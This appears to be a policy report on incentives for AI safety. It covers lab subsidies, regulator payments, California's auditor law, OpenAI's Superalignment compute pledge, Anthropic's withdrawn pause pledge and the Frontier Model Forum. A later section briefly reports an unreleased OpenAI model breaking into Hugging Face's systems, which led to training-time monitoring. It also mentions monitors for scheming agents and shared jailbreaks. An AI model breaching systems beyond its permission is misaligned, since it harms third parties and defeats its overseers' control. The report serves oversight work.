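A subsidy that raises the provider's contribution from 30 to 60 saves the firms a lot of duplicated work but leaves the products exactly as safe as before. A funder that tracked only the provider's spending would count it as a success. To raise the total in the first two rows, the government has to make training cheaper for the firms. If doubling the amount of useful training halves accidents, halving the cost of that training raises the total by about 41 percent. Once the provider does so much that the firms do none, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

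Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a provider subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit, an arrangement that would resemble the compulsory fund in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Fines and audits cost the government less but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the case for subsidies is stronger, because customers can punish a company for a chatbot's bad advice but can do little about a danger that has never occurred.

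### Dividing a fixed sum among everyone who cooperates

Governments usually set a budget before they know how many recipients will qualify. *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) models a group in which each player faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with every other member, and an outsider divides a fixed reward equally among all who cooperate.

The four-lab pool from the beginning of this report fits their model. Contributing costs a lab 12 units whatever the others do. With a reward of 30 units, a single contributor would get all 30, and two would get 15 each. Three would get 10 each, which is less than it costs them to contribute, so two labs contribute, two don't, and none has a reason to switch.

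| Size of the reward | Labs that contribute |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | None |
| 12 to 24 | One |
| 24 to 36 | Two |
| 36 to 48 | Three |
| Above 48 | Four |

Each lab that joins makes the fixed reward less attractive to the next. Paying each contributor 12 units instead would also cost 48 units under full cooperation, so the fixed reward is no cheaper if that is the aim. Its advantage is that the funder knows the total cost in advance.

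Cuesta and colleagues show that, in this version, only the reward and the cost of cooperating matter. The size of the public good makes no difference, because a lab benefits from the others' contributions whether or not it contributes.

A lab may lose less by cooperating as more labs do it, perhaps because a careful lab loses fewer customers when its rivals are careful too. Suppose a lab loses 12 units if it cooperates alone, 9 if one other lab cooperates, 6 if two do and 3 if three do.

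| Other labs cooperating | Cost of joining them | Reward needed to make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| One | 9 | 18 |
| Two | 6 | 18 |
| Three | 3 | 12 |

As the reward rises from zero, one lab starts cooperating at 12 units, and the other three all join at 18. The funder can then cut the reward towards 12 without losing anyone, because four cooperating labs need only 3 units each. If it cuts below 12, all four leave, and the funder must raise the reward to 18 again to get them back. Cuesta and colleagues find this pattern, which physicists call hysteresis, whenever the gain from defecting against a cooperator is less than half the gain from defecting against a defector.

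For a safety fund, this would be an argument for starting generously and spending less later. However, several rounds of budget cuts could do no visible harm before a slightly deeper one ended the cooperation altogether. A funder would also need to know which of the two tables described its situation, which is difficult because the labs' costs are mostly private.

### Who receives public money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud compute for work on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers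 access to computing power and data. The pilot's first call for proposals favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI.

The city government of Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies to firms that provide services based on large AI models (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*). Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. Qian and colleagues describe the purpose as helping firms to offer better products. In their model, consumers gain from the subsidies when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The model doesn't include safety, so it doesn't show whether subsidised firms would become more careful. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, these programmes are closer to a general price cut than to a reward for safety work.

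British and American safety money goes mainly to researchers outside the frontier labs, while the Chinese compute subsidies go to companies for commercial work. A grant is more likely to pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen if it goes to an academic who can't afford to train or test a large model, and the academic isn't racing anyone. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a published method that made safety compute twice as productive would double every lab's safety if the labs changed nothing else, without the funder paying for any performance compute. But the labs could respond by doing less safety work themselves, much as Tsoy's firms do when their provider does more.

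No one appears to have measured how much research any of these programmes added beyond what would have happened without them. Counting grants or the resulting papers doesn't measure this, because some of the researchers would have found other money. A funder could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, or by drawing lots among equally good proposals when there isn't enough compute for all of them. The same question applies to the labs' own pooled fund for safety research and to the compute that a lab promises to its safety team.

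Research grants have an advantage over most of the rewards tested in laboratory experiments because the methods they fund, once published, remain available after the grant ends, even though the researcher may move on to something else. In those experiments, contributions to a shared pool usually fall back when the payments for them stop.

### Paying the people who check

Rewarding labs for being safe requires someone to check whether they are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, who are paid by the government. The companies play a version of the race that Han and colleagues modelled, and a company caught skipping precautions must slow to half the safe speed.

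Each regulator chooses whether to be careful. Good staff and testing tools cost it 1 unit and give it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless regulator saves the money and catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face, and some are safe only when the regulator is careful.

The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. What Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators earn the following.

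| How companies behave | Careful, bounty | Careless, bounty | Careful, vigilant incentive | Careless, vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the last row, where a careful regulator persuades the companies to be safe. Because a bounty pays only for catching bad behaviour, the regulator then has nobody to catch and can't cover its costs. It becomes careless, and the companies become unsafe. In the simulations, companies under a bounty behave about as they would with no regulators at all. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 because no unsafe company got past it, while the careless one loses the payment.

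The first row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. If companies act safely whether or not regulators are careful, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators become less careful until some company notices and starts taking risks again. In Bashir and colleagues' work, users stopped checking for much the same reason. Bova and colleagues find that many, but not all, regulators stay careful in the range of risks where safety needs enforcing.

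By the same formulas, a larger payment, above about 2.8, would cover a careful regulator's costs even if all the companies were always unsafe. Many more regulators would then be careful, even where the risk is low and the companies would jointly do better by moving fast. Bova and colleagues treat this as overregulation and prefer a modest payment, except where accidents would seriously harm outsiders. That exception seems clearly to cover catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

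With the vigilant incentive, but not with a bounty, the government must discover some of the unsafe companies that its regulators missed, or it will never take any money back. It therefore needs competent inspectors of its own, even though the incentive is partly meant to pay for competent inspection.

Insurers could also check labs' precautions. A lab that passed an inspection could pay a lower premium, and one that failed could lose its cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, warns that insurance also weakens a company's own reason to be careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. It adds that insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers, or made only superficial checks. Its preferred remedy is to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its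 policyholders own. That would give the labs a direct interest in one another's precautions.

### What California's law gives an audited lab

An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and developers might have been rewarded for certification with protection in civil lawsuits, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex (*California Senate Bill SB813*). By January 2026 the bill included a new state commission on AI standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the certification nor the commission.

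Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI, instead of approving AI systems itself. Developers do not have to hire one. If a developer is sued over harm caused by its AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

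An audit therefore gives a lab a piece of evidence, but not immunity, a cap on damages or a presumption that it acted with reasonable care. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a commentary for companies, describes the exact meaning of the clause as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The law also provides that failing to meet one of its standards is not enough by itself to make a company liable.

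The proposal could be worth much more money to a lab than the law. If a lab sees a 5 percent chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit, its expected loss is $10 million, so full protection would be worth up to $10 million to it. An audit that lowered the chance to 4 percent would be worth $2 million, before subtracting the cost of the audit and of fixing whatever it found. The audit could even weaken the lab's position in court. A companion law, AB 1405, requires reports to describe the deficiencies that auditors find and how to remedy them, and a lab that left them alone might have to explain why. Careful labs would therefore gain more from an audit than careless ones, as they should under a good incentive, but careless labs can decline to be audited.

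Even full protection from lawsuits would be a weak reward for preventing the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster caused damage worth ten times a lab's assets, a tenth of the claims would be enough to ruin it, so protection from the rest would be worth nothing to it. Protection is most valuable for ordinary harms that a lab could afford to pay for, which its customers and insurers already give it some reason to prevent.

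The law lets auditors charge the companies they assess a normal market rate, but forbids them to accept terms that make any payment depend on the result. This stops a lab from paying extra for a favourable report, and it also seems to rule out a bounty for finding faults. An approved auditor can still lose its designation for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or failure to follow proper standards. That threat works a little like Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, provided the state notices when an auditor has missed something.

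The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. In an order signed on 18 September, Newsom moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for auditors from the start of 2028 to 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside frontier labs. Approved auditors must report to the state every year, starting at least twelve months after their designation, so on this timetable the first reports will probably arrive in 2028. The reports must cover the auditors' methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to show whether the audited labs became safer.

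## Two costly promises by single labs: OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's pause pledge

A lab can earn a reward for safety work before doing any of it. A public promise that would be expensive to keep may attract researchers and increase governments' trust as soon as the lab announces it, while most of the expense comes later. Two frontier labs made such promises in 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged a large amount of compute to safety research. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

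### Twenty percent of what?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

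OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, urging machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. A guaranteed supply of compute would have appealed to them, since many experiments on large models are impossible without it. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI planned to share the results and help make other companies' models safer, so the compute would have gone toward something close to a public good.

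The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and reported the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Those words limited the promise, because a lab that keeps buying chips soon has far more compute than it had on the day of the promise. Suppose OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the total then doubled every year. The table shows what share of the total would go to safety under three readings of the pledge.

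| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In this example, a pledge of 20 percent of each year's total would have required 300 units. OpenAI's actual pledge would have required 80 units on the most generous reading and 20 on the others. The team didn't know which reading applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent and gave possibilities much like the three in the table.

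### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got much less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. A later New Yorker report, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

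This was a clear shortfall if OpenAI owed the team 5 units a year, but if it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. OpenAI could also have argued that the pledge covered work on the problem by any of its teams, since it said in the announcement that it expected many of them to contribute. It didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

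The team's access to compute seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023, he voted with other board members to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped taking part in the team's work, so it lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this, though another said it had existed from the start. The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious plans.

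Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. In the reply that Kahn reports, they did not address the missing compute.

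OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research division (Goldman, 2024). Holmes grants in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more, but without a separate safety budget, it is harder to tell how much compute safety work gets.

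The pledge's reputational benefits also ran out. By August 2024, at least eight more researchers had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). If these departures were a penalty for breaking the promise, it came late and could easily have come later. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While the agreements were in force, the people best placed to report a broken promise risked losing their shares if they did so.

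### A promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level described dangerous abilities and the safeguards they required. Anthropic pledged to pause training, delay release or do both if it became able to build stronger models before it could put the required safeguards in place.

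Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more processing, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that it shouldn't reach that level between tests. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

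Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, although the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Anthropic hoped that other labs would follow, which it called a "race to the top". A lab that expects its rivals to copy its safeguards has less to fear from being careful, because they will soon bear the same burden.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its review of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties decisions about development and release to tests for catastrophic risks. The timing fits Anthropic's explanation, but some rivals might have written similar policies anyway, because the Alignment Research Center was promoting the idea and governments were already drafting proposals on responsible AI development. These frameworks also served as a foundation for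 laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so labs now have to continue part of what Anthropic did voluntarily.

Evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's own behaviour is somewhat better, though it comes from the company. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the third safety level. These programs screen requests and answers for help with weapons. Anthropic activated that level's safeguards for some models in May 2025. In the policy, it estimated that the security measures alone would occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees.

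Anthropic also adjusted the requirements. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It considered the added risk minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly changed the risk. That may be true, but a lab that writes its own requirements can always bring them closer to what it has managed to do.

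### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer required the company to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen. In terms of the inequality that Askell and colleagues used, Anthropic had lowered its estimate of how likely others were to cooperate.

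Anthropic gives three further reasons. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Second, the American government had shown little interest in regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

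The third reason is strong, because a promise that nobody can keep doesn't make anyone safer. The first is a weaker argument for dropping the pledge, since uncertainty about a threshold could equally be a reason to pause earlier, and Anthropic says it did apply stronger safeguards when it was unsure. Still, pausing is expensive, so a pledge to pause gives a company a reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous, and ambiguous tests make that conclusion easier to avoid.

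Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But a promise to pause was useful only if it applied when pausing would hurt the lab, and strong competitors are the main reason it would. One critic who had discussed the earlier policy with Anthropic employees said they had never described it as depending on what other companies did. Defenders could point to earlier proposals for such policies, which let a lab stop complying if a less careful developer was about to overtake it. Some critics also preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later.

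In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. After readers asked about pauses, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it considered this appropriate, as any company can. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that advises on the policy, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This change made the company easier to scrutinise but didn't restore any duty to pause.

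### When restraint depends on rivals

By 2025, both companies had written clauses that allowed them to relax their safeguards if a competitor was careless. Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy and made part of its duty to delay depend on rivals from the start.

| Clause | What has to happen | What follows | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state close to causing a catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions after consulting governments | Safeguards stay |
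| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes or is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its main rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Anthropic delays until it has made a strong safety case or matched its rivals | No duty to delay |

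The 2023 policy had explicitly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, "to avoid a 'race to the bottom'". The clause from May 2025 allowed a version of that excuse, on the grounds that once a rival had created a serious risk, Anthropic would add only a little more.

How much risk another lab adds depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. But each lab could separately lose control of a model. If each of four labs independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster this way, the first adds 10 percentage points to the total risk and the fourth still adds about 7. Anthropic's clause covered its thresholds for automated AI research as well as those for weapons, so it could have applied where the extra risk was large.

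OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. Before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause could loosen an important rule against releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says this rule isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

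The four conditions make a hasty response less likely, but one careless lab could still set off a chain of reductions in safeguards. If it cuts its safeguards from 100 to 10 on some scale, a second lab can go down to 20 and still be more protective. A third lab with a similar clause then has two precedents. A single lab couldn't start this chain if the clauses required at least two careless rivals before anyone could relax, but both 2025 clauses required only one.

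An exit clause can also help cooperation begin, because a lab that fears exploitation may refuse to promise anything unless it can leave. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, developers sign because the agreement binds them only if their rival signs too. If a lab publicly announces that it will relax its safeguards before it does so, a careless rival has time to correct the problem. The clause is more likely to protect cooperation if outsiders can verify that the trigger has been met and if the lab restores its original safeguards once the rival improves.

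The 2026 policy changes what happens when a lab can't tell how careful its rivals are, which will probably be most of the time. Suppose Anthropic has three rivals, all of them careful, and an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each one. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence about all three only 51 percent of the time. In the other 49 percent, this clause doesn't require Anthropic to delay, even though every lab is careful. The commitment for a clear lead doesn't require a delay in a close race either. The temptation to cut corners is likely to be strongest in a close race between labs that know little about each other's precautions.

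The new arrangement does give rivals a positive incentive, though. If all the leading rivals prove that their safeguards are strong, Anthropic must match them or wait, so their investment in safety doesn't put them at a disadvantage. One holdout can deprive the others of this reward. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard that it could introduce at similar or lower cost. It wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so, but such safeguards could spread this way even if the labs distrusted each other.

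An older promise by OpenAI shows how another contract can undermine such a clause. OpenAI's charter said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, reportedly made this clause his top safety demand in negotiations over Microsoft's investment. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he later found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. That veto could limit OpenAI's freedom to keep its promise without any change to the charter.

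### Newer commitments and how to check them

In August 2026, OpenAI again committed compute to safety, this time to monitor its training runs. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring and containment during training. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute a training run needs, and OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable runs.

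Unlike the 2023 pledge, this requirement grows with the company. Monitoring adds 20 units of compute to a run that needs 100, and 200 to a run ten times as large. But monitoring a lab's own models mainly prevents accidents at that lab, while the Superalignment team had planned to share its research. OpenAI also has a strong private reason to fund monitoring after a breach. The company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats it as an open question whether the new version will make these emergency measures permanent.

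Anthropic estimated that its security standard would require 5 to 10 percent of employees, but it didn't promise to keep that many. The 2026 policy makes a senior employee responsible for ensuring "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount. No frontier lab appears to publish an independently audited figure for the compute or staff it devotes to safety.

An auditor could check a compute pledge if the lab agreed in advance on a few details:

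- whether the share applies to existing compute or to each year's total;
- how much safety work should receive every quarter;
- which projects count, with reliability work for products listed separately;
- how to convert old and new chips into a common unit.

The last item matters because a team can receive a fair share of a lab's chips and still get much less computing power if its chips are the oldest. The auditor would also need the log of requests managers refused. With it, an auditor could have noticed the Superalignment team's problem within months, without waiting for anyone to resign. The lab wouldn't have to publish its total compute, because the auditor could see the records in confidence and report only the share.

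Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover whether the company became safer, so it is a weak test of most safety promises. It would suit a compute pledge well, because a reviewer could mostly use company records to check whether a team received its allocation. Protection for employees who report problems would also help. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

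### Decline, with a partial renewal

OpenAI's compute pledge never produced a documented rise in the team's share of compute, so it fails the first test of sustained cooperation. Anthropic's policy probably passes that test, and the safeguards it prompted have outlasted the promise to pause. That promise weakened in stages. In 2023 it made almost no allowance for rivals, by 2025 it had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic removed the general duty to pause, although the situation Anthropic feared had not happened. Over this period, the company committed itself to less while publishing more.

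OpenAI's monitoring requirement is a kind of renewal. It followed a breach and evidence of a dangerous new capability rather than an offer of a reward, and recoveries in an environmental cycle begin the same way. One recovery isn't enough to establish a cycle, and the two 20 percent figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to show a single rise and fall. A better test will come if OpenAI goes a year or two without a serious incident and has to decide whether to keep paying for the monitoring.

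## The Frontier Model Forum: a joint fund and shared safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic made their costly promises separately, but in July 2023, the month OpenAI made its compute pledge, they joined Google and Microsoft in founding the Frontier Model Forum. Competing labs can use this non-profit to fund safety research together and warn each other of dangers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

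To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page also require it to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These requirements should keep out the most careless companies, but they mostly concern what a company has in place when it applies, so a member could later halve its safety team without clearly breaking any of them.

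The members also fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or $500,000 per member in 2025 if all six paid equally. Elon Musk's lab, now called SpaceXAI, was not among the six, so information members share privately may not reach one of their main competitors.

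### A fund of about $12 million

In October 2023, the Forum and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, which would pay independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models and develop ways to test for them. The four founding companies contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) reproduces the announcement, which described "over $10 million in initial funding". The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives a total of $12 million but doesn't break it down by donor.

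The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Labs' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, it was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

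The fund asked for further proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In November 2025 it awarded over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, named in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It funded Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Toronto to study how AI agents sanction one another. Applicants had waited about a year, long enough that the models they wanted to study may have become obsolete.

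The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, an association that the labs control, then took over and now manages grants to people who test the labs' models. Nobody has shown that this has influenced an award, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant might hesitate to embarrass a member.

The two rounds used about $9.2 million, leaving at most $2.8 million before administrative costs. On its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum says it plans to spend "the remaining funds" on narrow projects and mentions no new contributions from the labs. The increase from "over $10 million" to $12 million could reflect a later donation or just a more exact figure. If the members don't contribute again, the fund probably has enough for one more small round.

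The labs don't publish comparable figures for their own safety spending, but the fund is clearly small by their standards. Even if the four founders had paid for all of it, each would have given $3 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired a single researcher from Apple in 2025 with a pay package of more than $200 million. That is over 16 times the whole fund, so the labs could easily afford to refill it. The British government's Alignment Project also started with more money than the fund.

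### What the labs tell each other

The Forum has done more to organise the exchange of safety knowledge. When Anthropic published ways to get around models' safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped to notify researchers at other member companies. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

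- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and tampering with training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by running their internal safety tests on each other's models and publishing the results. Felstead notes that they tested only models that were already public. A rival's tests can reveal problems that a lab's own staff have missed, but these came too late to affect the decision to release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, though it would also give each lab an early look at the other's next product.

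In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported, without giving numbers, that members had exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and had used this information to strengthen their systems. Two months later, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Distillation can produce a powerful copy without the original's safeguards, but the labs also have an obvious commercial reason to prevent it.

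| Date | What labs did | Who could see the results |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founded the Forum, with a mandate to set up ways of sharing | Not applicable |
| 2024 | Published joint papers on security, cyber defence and biological testing | Everyone |
| By March 2025 | Notified other members' researchers about jailbreaks and misuse | Members |
| March 2025 | Signed the information-sharing agreement | Members |
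| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models | Everyone |
| By February 2026 | Exchanged jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and protocols | Members |
| April 2026 | Three labs shared methods for detecting distillation | The labs involved |
| By October 2026 | Published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks | Everyone |

The number of ways for labs to share information has risen since 2023, with no sign of a cycle of rises and falls. This doesn't show that labs share more information. An agreement counts as one event in the table whether members use it every day or twice a year, and the Forum is unlikely to announce that its members have stopped sharing.

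The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) has the nearest thing to a repeated measure, a list of OpenAI's public reports on misuse. It has five entries for 2024 and two for the first half of 2025. Two of the 2024 entries have almost the same title and may be the same report. If they are, OpenAI published at a steady rate of about four a year. The list covers only one company, so it is weak evidence about the others.

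Some knowledge has also become less public. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that labs publish some results of biological safety tests, show others only to trusted experts and keep the rest to themselves. It plans to develop other tools that are too sensitive to release. There are good reasons for this, since a working jailbreak is useful to criminals as well as to rival labs. But a lab could contribute more to the Forum while publishing fewer papers, and outsiders would see only the decline. A complete record would have to cover each lab's papers, its rules for publishing them and what it shares privately.

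The Forum could fill much of this gap without revealing any jailbreaks. Each quarter, it could publish how many warnings members sent, how many members sent at least one, and how long recipients typically took to fix the problem. After a few years, these figures would show whether sharing was rising, falling or moving in cycles.

Incident reports may eventually provide another series. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished them from information sharing, because a company usually sends them to an authority after something has gone wrong and gets nothing in return. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for incident reports, tests before release and outside auditors, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).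 The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration, and it isn't clear how the new body would enforce its rules.

### Why warn a rival?

A lab that reports a jailbreak can expect useful warnings in return. Sending a warning takes little effort once a lab has found the problem, but it may save the recipient weeks of work or prevent a serious accident. Rewards of this kind worked best in the laboratory experiments.

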